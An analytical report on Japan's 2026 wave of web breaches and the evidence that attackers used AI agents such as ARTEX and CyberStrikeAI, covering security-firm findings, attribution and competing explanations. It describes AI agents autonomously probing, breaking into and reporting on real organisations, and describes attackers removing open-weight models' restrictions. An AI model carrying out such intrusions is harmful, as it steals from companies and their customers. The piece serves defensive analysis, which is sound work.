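In Japan, the early evidence came from the targets' side. An expert quoted in ITmedia's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (8 October 2026) said that outsiders could not be sure whether attackers had used AI in any one incident, but that the look of the attacks made it more natural to assume that they had.

The next day, Nishikawa (西川, 2026) published *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性*, an analysis for the security firm Cyber Security Cloud. Macnica had released a list of internet addresses for companies to look for in their logs. Nishikawa searched the firm's records for them and found more than 1,200 requests sent from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, apparently by a single attacker.

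That is an average of one request every two seconds, but only about four from each address. If a firewall blocked any address that sent 50 suspicious requests, an attacker who spread the requests evenly would never trigger the block.

The attacker first tried to get past a login page with SQL injection, then logged in with their own account and looked for a way to steal other users' points. They seemed to judge each response before taking the next step, which Nishikawa compared to the behaviour of an AI agent. A person would struggle to read a response every two seconds for 40 minutes. But a skilled attacker could have prepared many of the requests in advance and used an ordinary program to send them from different addresses, so the log alone does not prove that the attacker used an agent.

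GMO Cybersecurity reached a similar conclusion on 15 October from forensic logs, the records that investigators examine after an intrusion. Daiki Fukumori, who heads the firm's cybercrime centre, was almost certain that the attackers had used AI, according to Umebayashi. Fukumori drew partly on research into how to tell human and AI attacks apart in logs.

GMO also described attackers switching between hundreds of addresses, as in Nishikawa's case, and using AI to look for flaws in software versions not listed in published warnings. For example, a warning might list only versions 3 and 4 of the stationery chain's shop software. If the chain runs version 2, its staff may assume they are safe, even though nobody has checked that version for the same flaw. GMO did not connect either method to ARTEX (EconoTimes, *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies*, 2026).

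### The server aimed at Japanese companies

Four days later, GMO Cybersecurity had investigated the infrastructure attackers used in intrusions at Japanese companies and confirmed that they were using ARTEX.

Further work with outside organisations showed that the attackers had used this infrastructure to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of which ran sites in the same line of business. Almost all the targets were in Japan, although GMO cautioned that this covered only what it could observe.

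GMO compared this with CrowdStrike's findings and concluded that the attackers were running separate campaigns, each against one country and industry and each from its own server. It used this theory to search for more servers and found six that attackers were using, with AI, mainly against Japanese companies:

| Server | Main targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Digital gifts, retail |
| 2 | Education, gifts, printing |
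| 3 | Points and gifts, marketing |
| 4 | Insurance, finance |
| 5 | Online shopping, media, logistics |
| 6 | Online shopping |

Half of these servers targeted gift businesses, and the attacker in Nishikawa's logs was looking for other people's points. A thief can spend or resell digital gifts and points, so some of the attackers may have wanted these as well as personal data.

The concentration on particular industries that GMO found may be compatible with Sejiyama's conclusion that the attackers tried any public website holding personal data. GMO examined individual servers, while Sejiyama examined 81 breaches from the whole wave. Attackers who each concentrated on a few industries could together have produced the mixture of victims that Sejiyama found.

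Eight of the Japanese companies that GMO confirmed as targets announced leaks in September or October. GMO did not name them, but it shared its findings with law enforcement.

### Did all six servers run ARTEX?

GMO's post says that the six further servers used AI but does not name the tool. Li's article of 28 October cites Asia News Network, an alliance of Asian newspapers that share articles, as reporting that investigators had confirmed ARTEX on all six servers and that the tool was very probably involved in attacks on about 80 Japanese companies.

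Neither claim contradicts GMO's post. If the first server had about 20 targets, a total of 80 would leave an average of ten for each of the others. GMO may have given reporters details that it left out of the post. But Li does not explain the figure of 80 or say what ARTEX did to those companies, so both claims are weaker than what GMO published.

Li also writes that investigators found logs in Chinese and connections to models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI on the attack servers. CrowdStrike found the same models in South Korea, and Umebayashi notes that GMO's post did not identify the models used in the Japanese cases, so Li may have combined the two investigations.

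Some headlines also overstated the evidence. The Swiss news site Blick titled a story from the news agency AFP *Un IA chinoise a piraté des millions de données au Japon* (2026) ("A Chinese AI hacked millions of pieces of data in Japan"). EconoTimes points out that GMO did not say how much data the attackers had taken.

The title of GMO's post says GMO confirmed AI as the source of "many" of the recent attacks. The post covers seven sets of attack infrastructure and eight companies with disclosed leaks. Macnica had counted 216 web-system breaches by late October, so even if all eight companies' breaches were included, they would make up less than 4% of that count. AI's true share could be much higher, because GMO saw only some of the attackers' servers.

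### Did ARTEX cause the eight leaks?

The eight companies are unlikely to be among the targets by coincidence. If 20,000 Japanese businesses ran websites of this kind and 500 of them disclosed leaks in September and October, a random list of 80 would include about two of the 500. GMO found eight, and the lists may have been shorter than 80.

However, the targets were not a random sample. A badly protected website can attract several attackers, so some of the eight may have lost their data to somebody else. GMO also did not say when the attackers targeted each company, so some of the attempts may have come after the leak.

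Finding the stationery chain's name on a target list would show that somebody planned to attack it. To show that the attack succeeded, investigators would need further evidence, such as requests from the same server in the chain's logs at the time the data was taken, or a copy of its membership list on the server. Even that would not prove that ARTEX found the way in, because attackers can run several tools from one server. A session history like those in South Korea could show whether ARTEX did.

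GMO may have some of this evidence. It found the first server by tracing real intrusions, which is a stronger connection than a name on a list, and it may have withheld details to protect the victims or the police investigation. Its published findings make it very likely that people using ARTEX broke into at least one Japanese company, but the tool's role in each of the eight leaks remains unknown.

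### Was one group responsible?

GMO said the eight leaks showed that a single group had caused several of the breaches. The division of industries among the servers gives this some support, since one group might split its work that way. But the division is not very neat, with gifts on three servers and online shopping on two. Separate attackers might also specialise, each looking for more sites like the one they had already broken into.

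GMO's search method may also have made the servers look more alike than attack servers generally do. GMO looked for servers that used AI and targeted a single country and particular industries, so it would have been less likely to find servers that did not fit.

The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of a common attacker. If Li's dates are right, anyone could download the tool for more than ten weeks, so unconnected attackers could each have used it against Japanese companies.

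GMO inferred that attackers were using the same methods in Japan and South Korea, but CrowdStrike's report did not establish that one operator was behind both campaigns, according to EconoTimes. The campaigns shared a tool, took place at about the same time and concentrated on particular industries. GMO did not report stronger evidence of a single operator, such as a server used in both campaigns, the same account with a model supplier, or another copy of the Chinese instructions that CrowdStrike found.

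The two firms also described different kinds of attacker. CrowdStrike's suspect was inexperienced, whereas Fukumori believed that skilled attackers had carefully studied the gaps in Japanese companies' defences and were using AI to exploit them. This difference might suggest separate attackers, but it does not rule out a common one. If AI supplied most of the skill in South Korea, a beginner's attacks could look like an expert's in the victim's logs.

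### A thousand suspected servers

By mid-November, a Japanese-led investigation had found a much larger infrastructure of about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). JPCERT/CC was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most held AI tools such as ARTEX, which the attackers used to look for weaknesses and steal configuration files.

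The attackers were scanning for weaknesses worldwide, so many of the servers may have had nothing to do with the breaches in Japan. The description "tools such as ARTEX" also leaves unclear how many ran ARTEX itself. The number of servers doesn't show how many attackers there were, either. CrowdStrike linked its one suspect to two addresses, and if GMO is right that attackers set up a new server for each campaign, a small group could have run many of the servers.

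## How much of the work did AI do?

Attackers who targeted Japan in 2026 relied on AI to very different degrees. Trend Micro examined three of their servers. On the first, AI agents handled the whole process, from surveying a target to writing up the results. On the second, people led the attacks and used AI to plan and to write tools. On the third, AI only helped to write tools. The only theft reported among the three cases was in the second.

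### AI-driven and AI-assisted attacks

AI-driven and AI-assisted attacks differ mainly in whether an AI agent or a person decides what to do after each result. Suppose an attacker's request to the stationery chain's server returns an error message. In an AI-driven attack, an agent reads the error and chooses the next request, while in an AI-assisted attack a person does so, perhaps with a chatbot's help in understanding the error.

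An AI-driven attack still needs people to install the software, get access to a language model and decide what to do with any stolen data. AI can also matter a great deal in an AI-assisted attack, since a beginner who can't write an attack tool may be unable to attack without AI to write one.

The same attacker can work both ways. CrowdStrike's suspect in South Korea used ARTEX to find weaknesses in banks and also asked Claude to help find groups that sell data.

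Security firms don't always use the terms this way. Trend Micro, for example, described two campaigns in Latin America in which AI agents drove break-ins at government bodies and financial organisations, but called them a sign that "AI-assisted attacks" were spreading. One of the campaigns began in late 2025, at least six months before Japan's surge.

### Trend Micro's three cases

Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) ("Not only ARTEX"), by Joseph C. Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa, appeared on 23 October, four days after GMO Cybersecurity announced that it had found ARTEX. The attackers had left the three servers exposed to the internet. The servers contained attack tools, target lists, results, logs and histories of the commands the attackers had typed.

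The researchers considered the three cases separate from the known ARTEX attacks, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The table follows that article's account:

| Case | Period in 2026 | Role of AI | Reported theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A short period in October | Agents handled the whole process | None |
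| B | 24 days in August and September | Planning and writing tools | Land and business records, Windows logins, email data |
| C | January to October | Writing tools | None |

#### Case A: a team of AI agents

The attacker in case A used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing tool like ARTEX. Attackers had already used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against Fortinet firewalls.

The tool divided the work among 44 AI agents, which handled finding flaws, breaking in, keeping access, stealing data and writing reports. Against the stationery chain, for example, one agent might list the online shop's pages, another test the login page, and a third write up the findings.

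The number 44 is a poor measure of how capable the system was. One language model can fill every role if the software gives it different instructions and tools each time, so the number mostly reflects how many parts someone divided the work into.

The system could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. An attacker who didn't know the language would have needed help to write convincing ones without it.

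The attacker targeted at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The targets also included organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. For each of the 19, the server held an index of evidence and a report in the same format. The researchers concluded that the platform, not an attacker, had produced these reports. This is good evidence that AI did much of the work. If one person needed a day to test and write up each target, all 19 would take almost four working weeks.

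However, the 19 organisations were not necessarily victims of a breach. The researchers called the activity against them "validation", which means checking whether a suspected flaw is real. In the stationery chain's app, an agent could confirm that the check was missing by retrieving one other member's profile. The platform could then have gone on to steal the membership list, but The Hacker News reports no theft in this case.

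The server shows that the attacker had automated the whole process and that the agents had tested real organisations. It is less clear how far the agents got with each one. The attacker probably still chose the targets, or at least set limits on the agents' search for them.

#### Case B: people in charge

In case B, people ran the attacks and used a language model to speed up planning and tool writing. One target was a server for a geographic information system, which stores maps and related records. The attackers stole land-registry and commercial records, Windows logins and email data.

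The attackers got into the map server with its default login, the username and password that a product comes with. This step did not require AI, because anyone who found the server could have looked up the default password and done the same. AI may have helped the attackers find the server or extract the data.

The attackers also targeted AI services, including platforms that companies use to build AI into their work. They wanted a large amount of cheap computing capacity for running AI models. An agent may call its model hundreds of times during one attack, and those calls cost money. If attackers took over the stationery chain's account with an AI supplier, they could run their agents at the chain's expense.

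It is unclear whether the attackers obtained any capacity this way. If they did, they could use AI much more heavily in later attacks, possibly moving from AI-assisted campaigns to AI-driven ones.

#### Case C: an experienced attacker

The attacker in case C ran at least six campaigns, the earliest in January. The researchers described this person or group as experienced, with established ways of automating attacks and tracking the results. They found signs of AI use only in the making of tools and scripts.

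The attacker mainly targeted Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha devices that sit between a company's internal network and the internet. Some were VPN devices, which let staff connect to the network from outside. The attacker relied on published vulnerabilities, the devices' own management functions, and logins found in configuration files. The attacker showed little sign of choosing targets carefully and went for whatever exposed devices turned up.

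Another set of targets used WebLogic, Oracle's software for running business applications. The attacker's lists of WebLogic servers included organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

Many ordinary programmers now use AI to write code, so we can learn little about an attack from finding AI-written scripts on the attacker's server. Someone this experienced could probably have written them without AI, only more slowly. If getting help with code makes an attack "AI-powered", the term will soon cover most hacking.

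Case C also looks different from most of the surge. A VPN device gives access to a company's internal network, whereas most of the autumn's leaks came from websites and apps. A break-in through one would not, by itself, belong in Macnica's count of web-system breaches.

### Old weaknesses and more attempts

Chen and Matsukawa concluded that AI's role varied widely, but that attackers were still getting in the same ways as before, through outdated systems open to the internet and through poor settings. They said "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but compared AI to a bigger workforce that let attackers try thousands of possible ways in at once.

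Cases B and C, which involved a default login and published vulnerabilities, fit this conclusion well. Changing a default password keeps out an AI agent as well as a human.

But rare faults become more dangerous when attackers can examine more targets. Suppose one online shop in 1,000 has a serious fault. A person who examines 20 shops a day would need about 50 days to find one. An AI system that examines 2,000 a day would find about two every day, and a faulty shop that had been safe only because nobody had time to examine it would no longer be safe.

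Default passwords and known vulnerabilities are an old problem, because ordinary scanners could already check thousands of sites for them. AI should make more difference with faults in a site's own code, but neither case B nor case C is an example of this. The researchers' comparison with unlocked doors may therefore understate what AI adds.

#### What three servers cannot show

The researchers did not know which AI models the attackers had used, or the full extent of the attacks outside Japan. They found no evidence that the same people were behind any two of the cases. All three cases shared Chinese-language features, according to TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026).

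Three servers are too few to estimate how many attacks were AI-driven. They are also an unusual sample, since the researchers could study them only because the attackers had left them exposed. The sample would exclude more careful attackers, who may use AI more or less than these did.

Attackers had AI tools on most of the about 1,000 servers in the later Japan-led investigation and used them to steal configuration files, among other things. These files can contain database passwords, so stealing them may be an early step in a larger theft. The Straits Times quoted the analyst Ken Sajo as saying that AI attacks were still at an early stage and that more sophisticated ones would follow.

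### An attacker in the logs

Cyber Security Cloud drew its evidence from the requests that reached the websites it monitors, and it had no attack server to examine. The analysis Nishikawa published on 9 October covered traffic from 18 September to 8 October, but the records were incomplete, especially for the first 11 days.

The 40-minute attack, which involved 1,200 requests from 326 addresses, was one of several of that size. Requests from the different addresses contained the same identifier, so Nishikawa treated them as the work of one attacker.

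On one site, the attacker went through five stages:

1. They tried SQL injection on the login page, to get in without a valid account or to steal data directly.
2. When that failed, they logged in with an account that they had apparently created beforehand.
3. They tried SQL injection again, this time on functions that only members could use.
4. When that failed too, they looked for a way to take other users' loyalty points.
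5. They left. Nishikawa found no sign that they came back to the same site on another day.

Nishikawa does not report that the attacker managed to steal any points.

The methods also varied between sites. On some, the attacker used sqlmap, a well-known program that tests for SQL injection automatically. On others, the requests came from general-purpose tools, or appeared to come from a Windows browser or an Android phone. Nishikawa suggests that the attacker chose the method based on whether the target was a website or the server behind an app.

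#### Why it looked like an agent

The requests came too quickly for a person to have typed each one, but they did not look like those of a typical attack tool. Such tools often send many requests in a short time or follow a regular pattern, and Nishikawa saw neither.

The attacker also changed approach after each failure. On the stationery chain's site, an agent that failed to get past the login page could open an account, find that members can transfer points to each other, and test whether the server checks that the points belong to the sender. A conventional scanner would not normally do this, because it requires working out what a thief might want from the site.

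#### Other explanations

A conventional program can also change its approach if its author has planned for each failure. It could have one rule to use the spare account if it can't get past the login page, and another to look for a points page after logging in. The order of the five stages is fairly obvious, because it makes sense to try to get in from outside before testing what a member can do. The author could also add random pauses to make the requests look less mechanical.

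A skilled person could also have used an ordinary program to send most of the requests and pick out unusual responses. Nishikawa does not say how many separate decisions the 1,200 requests involved. If each decision produced 200 requests, there would have been only six decisions, and the attacker would have had more than six minutes to think about each.

The use of sqlmap doesn't settle the question, since a person can run it and so can an agent.

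The number of sites attacked at once doesn't show how much of the work AI did. Nishikawa did not see the same addresses attacking several sites at the same time, and took this as a sign of a single attacker. It might also suggest that a person was in charge, because an automated system could easily attack many sites at once. But Cyber Security Cloud sees only part of the internet, and an attacker trying to avoid notice might have told an AI agent to attack one site at a time.

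Nishikawa acknowledged that the use of AI was inferred from behaviour and that the firm had found no direct trace of it. Macnica had also said on 7 October that there was not yet any log or other trace of attackers using AI, though it worried that AI would speed up their research.

A website owner could look for better evidence by setting a trap. The stationery chain, for example, could hide a sentence in the code of its login page giving an address for a backup of the membership list. A simple program would not act on the sentence. A person might find it eventually, but a language model could request the address within seconds. An attacker who did that repeatedly, on different pages, would probably be using a language model.

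### Ranking the evidence

Attackers' servers are better evidence of AI use than victims' logs because they may hold the AI agent's own records, though the logs better show what happened to the victim. The most convincing evidence would be a request in an agent's session history that also appears in the victim's log a moment later. Nobody has published such a match for any of Japan's breaches.

An agent's session history on a server is stronger evidence of AI's role than an installed AI tool, which the attacker may never have used. AI-written scripts are evidence that AI assisted the attack, but they don't show that an agent made any decisions.

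Experts can still learn a lot from logs. EconoTimes reported that GMO Cybersecurity had inferred from logs that attackers were using AI before it confirmed the use of ARTEX. That confirmation supports the firm's general conclusion but does not prove that the experts judged each intrusion correctly.

Speed and volume are the weakest evidence of AI use, because ordinary programs have long been able to send thousands of requests a second. Security systems detected 1.07 billion attacks on websites between July and September, which suggests a lot of automation but is almost no help in judging how much AI was involved.

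| Evidence | Strength as evidence of AI use | Examples | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of an agent's work on an attack server | Very strong | Session histories from South Korea, uniform reports in case A | In case A, whether the attacker stole anything |
| AI attack tools on a server | Strong | ARTEX on the server that GMO Cybersecurity found | Which breaches the tool caused |
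| Signs of AI in an attacker's scripts | Strong for AI-assisted, very weak for AI-driven | Case C | Whether AI did anything except write code |
| Behaviour in a victim's logs | Moderate | The five stages that Nishikawa described | Whether a person or a conventional program was responsible |
| Speed or volume alone | Weak | 1.07 billion detected attacks in three months | Whether AI was involved at all |

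## Who was behind the attacks, and why was Japan hit?

Nobody has publicly established who carried out most of Japan's web-system breaches in 2026. Security firms have linked some of the year's attacks to Russian-speaking ransomware groups, and others to people using Chinese-language tools. The two sets may be unrelated.

Experts also disagree about why breaches rose so fast. Cheap AI agents that can examine one website after another are the explanation that best fits the timing. But these agents work in any country, and British authorities also reported a rise in such attacks, so the agents don't explain why Japan in particular suffered so much.

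### Russian-speaking ransomware groups

The broadest public attribution comes from Tom Kellermann, a vice-president at TrendAI, a unit of Trend Micro. In late October he told Anderson and colleagues that prominent Russian-speaking criminal groups such as LockBit and Qilin were behind many of the attacks on Japan. He also mentioned suspicions that the groups had worked with North Korean hackers in some cases.

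LockBit and Qilin are ransomware groups. Qilin emerged in 2022 under the name Agenda and rents its software to other criminals, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). An attack using Qilin's software may therefore be the work of a customer with little connection to the people who wrote it.

Talos, the threat research team of the network company Cisco, counted 90 ransomware attacks on Japanese organisations between January and July 2026, only four more than in the same months of 2025. *Ransomware incidents in Japan in the first half of 2026* (Takeda, 2026) lists The Gentlemen as the most active group, with 14 attacks. Qilin and another group, SafePay, had seven each, and LockBit ranked lower. Talos therefore linked at most 14 of the 90 attacks to Qilin and LockBit combined, although it could not identify the group in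 every case.

Takeda adds that Russian speakers may be involved in The Gentlemen's attacks. Kellermann could be right about the language even if the two groups he named played a fairly small part in the first seven months. Different groups may also have been active by late October, since very few of those Talos saw in early 2025 turned up again in 2026.

None of this identifies who stole data from websites. Ransomware groups and web-data thieves seem to favour different victims. Manufacturers made up 34% of the ransomware victims in Talos's figures, the largest share of any industry. A manufacturer may have no membership list worth stealing, but it loses money every hour its factory is shut down. The web-system breaches in Macnica's data, by contrast, involved online shops, membership services and booking pages.

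One group could carry out both kinds of attack. But a week before Kellermann's comments appeared, Trend Micro's own researchers had described a different set of attackers on three servers that shared Chinese-language features. Kellermann was probably speaking about ransomware, or about cybercrime in general.

### The arrest in Osaka

On 8 October, in the middle of the wave of disclosures, Japan's National Police Agency confirmed the arrest and extradition of a 28-year-old Russian accused of involvement in Qilin. Germany had issued the warrant over a ransomware attack on a German company (Greig, 2026, *Japan confirms arrest of Russian Qilin operative, extradition to Germany*), so the arrest was not a breakthrough in the Japanese cases.

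The authorities detained the man on 26 May while he was on holiday in Osaka, according to The Insider, which cites the German magazine Der Spiegel. German police say he worked for Qilin mainly as a developer and received a substantial share of the ransoms. He left Japan in June, according to a report cited by Greig, or on 2 October, according to The Insider. In both accounts, the arrest came more than a month before disclosures began to climb in July.

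Qilin answered the television network JNN's questions about the arrest, according to News On Japan's *Hackers Warn Japan Has One of World's Worst Cybersecurity*. It neither confirmed nor denied that the man was a member. It said it worked with more than 300 people worldwide and that pressure from investigators had never stopped it. It also called Japan's computer security among the worst in the world and predicted more attacks on Japanese companies and government agencies.

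The group called this a professional assessment, not a threat. But a group that makes its money from extortion benefits from frightening future victims, so its opinion is weak evidence about Japanese security.

### Chinese-language evidence

CrowdStrike called the person who used ARTEX against South Korean banks an "unknown threat actor", even though one session contained personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong. Such details can be false or belong to someone else.

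The language evidence is weaker in the Japanese cases. Trend Micro's three servers had Chinese-language features, and Li mentions logs in Chinese but may have been describing the South Korean investigation.

Chinese text on a server may come from the tool or from the person using it. A French speaker who downloaded the Chinese-developed ARTEX might well end up with Chinese menus and instructions on the server. Questions the attacker typed to an AI model are better evidence of the attacker's own language, but they do not show where the attacker lives or who, if anyone, gave the orders.

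To show that a government directed the attacks, investigators would need further evidence, such as a server that a known state group had used before. The choice of targets can also help. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) describes persistent operations against Japan by China for strategic intelligence collection, by North Korea to raise revenue, and by Russia for espionage.

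Some of the attackers in Japan looked for loyalty points and digital gifts, which suggests they wanted money. That motive fits North Korea better than China or Russia, but it fits ordinary criminals equally well. A foreign intelligence service would have more use for the data at the Digital Agency or at JOGMEC, the agency that secures supplies of metals and energy, but no public evidence connects either breach to a state.

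The attackers cannot be identified from the tool ARTEX alone. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. As of early December, no government appears to have formally blamed a state or a named group for Japan's web-system breaches.

### Public claims of responsibility

In August, three activist hacking groups, NoName057(16), Dark Storm Team and BD Anonymous, claimed denial-of-service attacks on Japanese targets, according to IntelFusions' *Japan takes a month of hacktivist DDoS and real breaches* (2026). A denial-of-service attack floods a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors cannot reach it. The claimed targets included government agencies, financial institutions, museums and websites connected with the police.

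These attacks do not copy any data, so they would not add to Macnica's count. They are also hard to confirm because, as IntelFusions points out, a website that was slow for an hour looks the same afterwards as one that nobody attacked.

Ransomware groups publish their victims' names to pressure the victims into paying. A thief who copies a membership list to use or sell has no such reason to announce the theft. The hackers who tried to extort money from GMO Internet published a statement, but their identity remains unknown.

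Someone selling stolen data may have bought it from someone else, so the attackers' own servers provide better evidence of their identity. Investigators have described only a few of those servers in detail.

### Why Japan, and why from July?

Most proposed explanations cover either why Japan suffered so many breaches or why the breaches began to rise in July, but a full explanation has to cover both.

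| Explanation | Could it make Japan a better target than other countries? | Could it explain a rise from July? |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes the language barrier | Yes | Poorly, because AI could write good Japanese years earlier |
| AI makes it cheap to study individual sites | No | Yes, especially in September and October |
| Old or badly protected systems | Yes, if Japan's are worse than other countries' | Not alone |
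| Valuable personal data | Yes | Not alone |
| Stolen logins on sale | Only if more were on sale than elsewhere | Only if sales also rose |
| Breaches that surfaced late | No | In part, mainly in October |

### The language barrier

Japanese companies used to have some protection because few foreign criminals know Japanese. In News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks*, a researcher at a British defence and security institute argues that AI has changed the economics of attacking these companies.

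The argument applies best to ransomware and phishing. A ransomware gang has to convince the victim that it holds the data, agree on a price and explain how to pay. AI can now handle much of that conversation in Japanese. It can also write phishing emails in natural Japanese, without the clumsy phrasing that used to make recipients suspicious.

But ransomware grew much less than web-system breaches did. Talos found about 5% more ransomware attacks up to July than a year earlier, and Macnica counted about a quarter more per month from January to October than in 2025. Macnica's separate count of web-system breaches had reached 2.6 times the 2025 total by late October. If the surge had come mainly from the loss of the language barrier, the attacks that need the most Japanese should have grown fastest.

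An attacker can copy a membership list without talking to anybody. The stationery chain's app has Japanese buttons, but the requests behind them probably use English labels such as "member_id" and "points", because programmers in many countries name things in English. Some Japanese would still help an attacker open an account or understand an error message. AI can supply that, but the advantage is smaller than being able to negotiate a ransom.

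The attacks on South Korean banks support the argument, since few foreign criminals know Korean either. But British organisations also reported more AI-assisted attacks in the autumn, which counts against it, because English never gave them much protection from foreign criminals.

### Cheaper attacks on individual sites

An attacker has to study a site to find a fault in its own code, and AI agents can do much of this work. Yutaka Sejiyama of Macnica told the broadcaster TBS there was "no doubt" attackers were using AI extensively, "judging from the circumstances", according to News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. Macnica had said days earlier that it knew of no log or other trace of AI, so Sejiyama was inferring its use from the pattern of attacks. The confirmation that attackers had used ARTEX came a week later.

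Sejiyama also suspected that the attackers were using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Unlike users of commercial chatbots, criminals can remove these models' restrictions and run them on their own computers, where no AI company can cut off their access.

A gradual fall in the cost of searching websites for faults could produce a sudden jump in attacks. Suppose a stolen list of 5,000 members sells for $100, and one website in 50 has a fault a thief could use. If examining a site costs $20, finding a faulty one costs $1,000 on average, and the thief loses money. At $3 a site, the average is $150, which is still more than the list sells for. At $1, it falls to $50, and examining the website of every small shop in the country becomes profitable.

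The dates fit fairly well, since ARTEX was available before the sharpest rise in breaches. It came out too late to explain the increase earlier in July, but attackers had other tools. Martin lists five similar tools that British authorities have named, and the attacker in Trend Micro's case A used yet another.

Attacks have become cheaper, which could explain why breaches rose. But something else must have led so many attackers to Japan, because a tool that anyone can download works just as well against companies in other countries.

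### Old systems and old faults

More than 60% of Japanese companies still use old systems, according to Recorded Future figures that Li cites. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as old or how other countries compare. Experts who spoke to Anderson and colleagues also blamed outdated infrastructure, which they said AI agents and free hacking tools had made easier to exploit.

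A system's age is not a reliable sign of how secure it is. The stationery chain's app could be only a year old and still lack the check that protects members' profiles.

Hiroshi Kawaguchi, who runs a security firm, argued that the faults behind the breaches had existed for months or years. He was one of several experts the technology site @IT interviewed between 6 and 9 October. Tabuchi (田渕, 2026) published their answers on 27 October in an article titled *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”* ("The 'real cause' Japanese companies avoid facing by blaming cyberattacks on AI").

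Kawaguchi said in an interview that the victims had left problems unfixed and had been lucky until attackers came across them. Kawaguchi thought the attackers had probably used AI to examine and attack large numbers of sites, but stressed that there was no evidence of this. GMO Cybersecurity announced its evidence ten days after the interview.

A fault that has existed for years cannot by itself explain a jump in July. If the stationery chain's app has lacked its check since 2023, something else must explain why nobody took the membership list until September 2026. More attackers may have been looking, or the same attackers may have been able to look at more sites. Kawaguchi's account includes both old faults and new searches, and it works better as a combination of the two than as an alternative to the AI explanation.

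### The value of Japanese personal data

According to Li, Recorded Future also argues that Japanese personal data is worth a lot on the dark web because the country's financial companies check identities strictly. A bank that checks carefully won't accept an invented customer, so a fraudster needs a real person's details. Successful fraud can also pay well, since Japan has the world's second-largest pool of savings, as Anderson and colleagues note.

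AI may have made stolen data more useful. A name and email address are of little use alone, but another leaked list may contain the same person's card number or travel plans. AI can match entries across large, messy lists and write a message tailored to each person.

News On Japan describes a September fraud in which people who had booked accommodation received emails containing their real booking details. The emails told them to re-enter their card details or pay urgently. It is unclear whether the criminals used AI, but the case shows why a list of bookings can be worth stealing.

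High prices for stolen data would make Japan a good target in any year. They would explain the timing only if they had jumped in the summer of 2026, and neither Li nor News On Japan reports that. Thieves do have a reason to hurry with licence images, because banks must stop relying on pictures of documents in April 2027, but identity images made up only a small part of the leaked data.

The variety of sites that the attackers broke into, including a library catalogue, also fits this explanation badly.

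### Logins for sale

Motoki Nishio had a different explanation, telling @IT that logins for nearly all of the victim companies had gone on sale just before the attacks. Criminals who steal logins often sell them to others, who can then get into a system without looking for a security flaw.

Victims blamed a stolen login or a password attack for only four of the 81 breaches in Sejiyama's tally, but they gave no cause for 65, and stolen logins could account for many of those.

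The claim is hard to judge without a comparison to similar companies that weren't breached. Suppose 95% of the victims had logins on sale. That would be strong evidence that the logins mattered if only 10% of the other companies had them too, but almost no evidence if 90% did. A company with thousands of employees may have at least one stolen login on the market at almost any time, and if sellers add new ones every week, some will appear just before any given date.

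Investigators would also have to check which systems each login gave access to. A sales assistant's password for an online training course, for example, would not let a thief into the stationery chain's membership database.

Sales of Japanese logins could explain the surge only if they rose at about the same time as breaches. Even then, AI could have played a part, because an agent can try purchased logins on many systems much faster than a person can.

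### Did attacks rise, or only disclosures?

Toshio Nawa, a visiting researcher at a graduate school for information security, told @IT that people should not look for a single reason for the jump since September. Some announcements concerned older intrusions, and others updated what companies had already said. Several clients of one provider might also announce the same breach. On 6 October, he saw no basis for attributing the incidents to AI or to a coordinated attack by one group.

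GMO Cybersecurity's findings on ARTEX have since superseded the first part of that judgement for some of the attacks. The second part still holds because the evidence that a single group was behind the attacks remains weak.

Nawa was more concerned about how far the damage from one breach can spread. Companies share data with contractors and cloud services and lose track of who has access to it. Some of it stays with contractors whose work has ended, or on systems nobody uses any more. Similarly, many of the people affected by Times Car's leak had stopped using the service. This helps explain why so many records leaked in each breach, but companies had been building up such data for years.

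Yasuhiko Taniwaki, a former deputy head of the government's cybersecurity centre, also doubts that attacks themselves soared after the summer. Taniwaki has run the internet provider IIJ since April 2025 and had to deal with a breach there just after taking over. In an interview with Nonaka in *｢AIの仕業｣なのか？* (野中, 2026), Taniwaki cited figures from police sensors that detect suspicious traffic. In the first half of 2026, the sensors recorded 13,687 access attempts a day for each internet address, about 51% more than a year earlier.

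These figures suggest that attackers were already searching more actively before July. Security systems detected 1.8 times as many SQL injection attempts in September as in July, so at least one kind of attack kept growing.

In the first six months of the year, police figures show that searches were up by half, but disclosed breaches stayed at about six a month. Attackers may have spent the spring finding weak sites that they broke into in the summer. Or they may have broken into some of those sites at once, and the owners took months to notice.

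Taniwaki's first reason for the rise in disclosures is that one attack can lead many companies to announce a breach. This happens with attacks on service providers, but it cannot explain the fourfold rise in Macnica's monthly rate, because Macnica counts each provider only once.

### Does blaming AI hide the real cause?

Sen Ueno told @IT that people who blame AI for the damage in Japan are looking away from the real cause. The experts in the article agreed that the attackers had used familiar methods to break in, and one anonymous expert said companies could take basic precautions without spending money.

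Takayuki Sugiura put more weight on how the attackers had changed, saying that AI agents had become better than ordinary security engineers at breaking into systems. Later in October, Li cited a similar view from Hiroshi Tokumaru of the security firm EG Secure Solutions, who said the balance between attack and defence had broken down.

The South Korean case gives Sugiura some support, because an apparently inexperienced attacker got into several banks with AI tools. Trend Micro's case B gives less support. The attackers got into a map server with its default password, which requires no skill, so an agent's skill makes little difference there.

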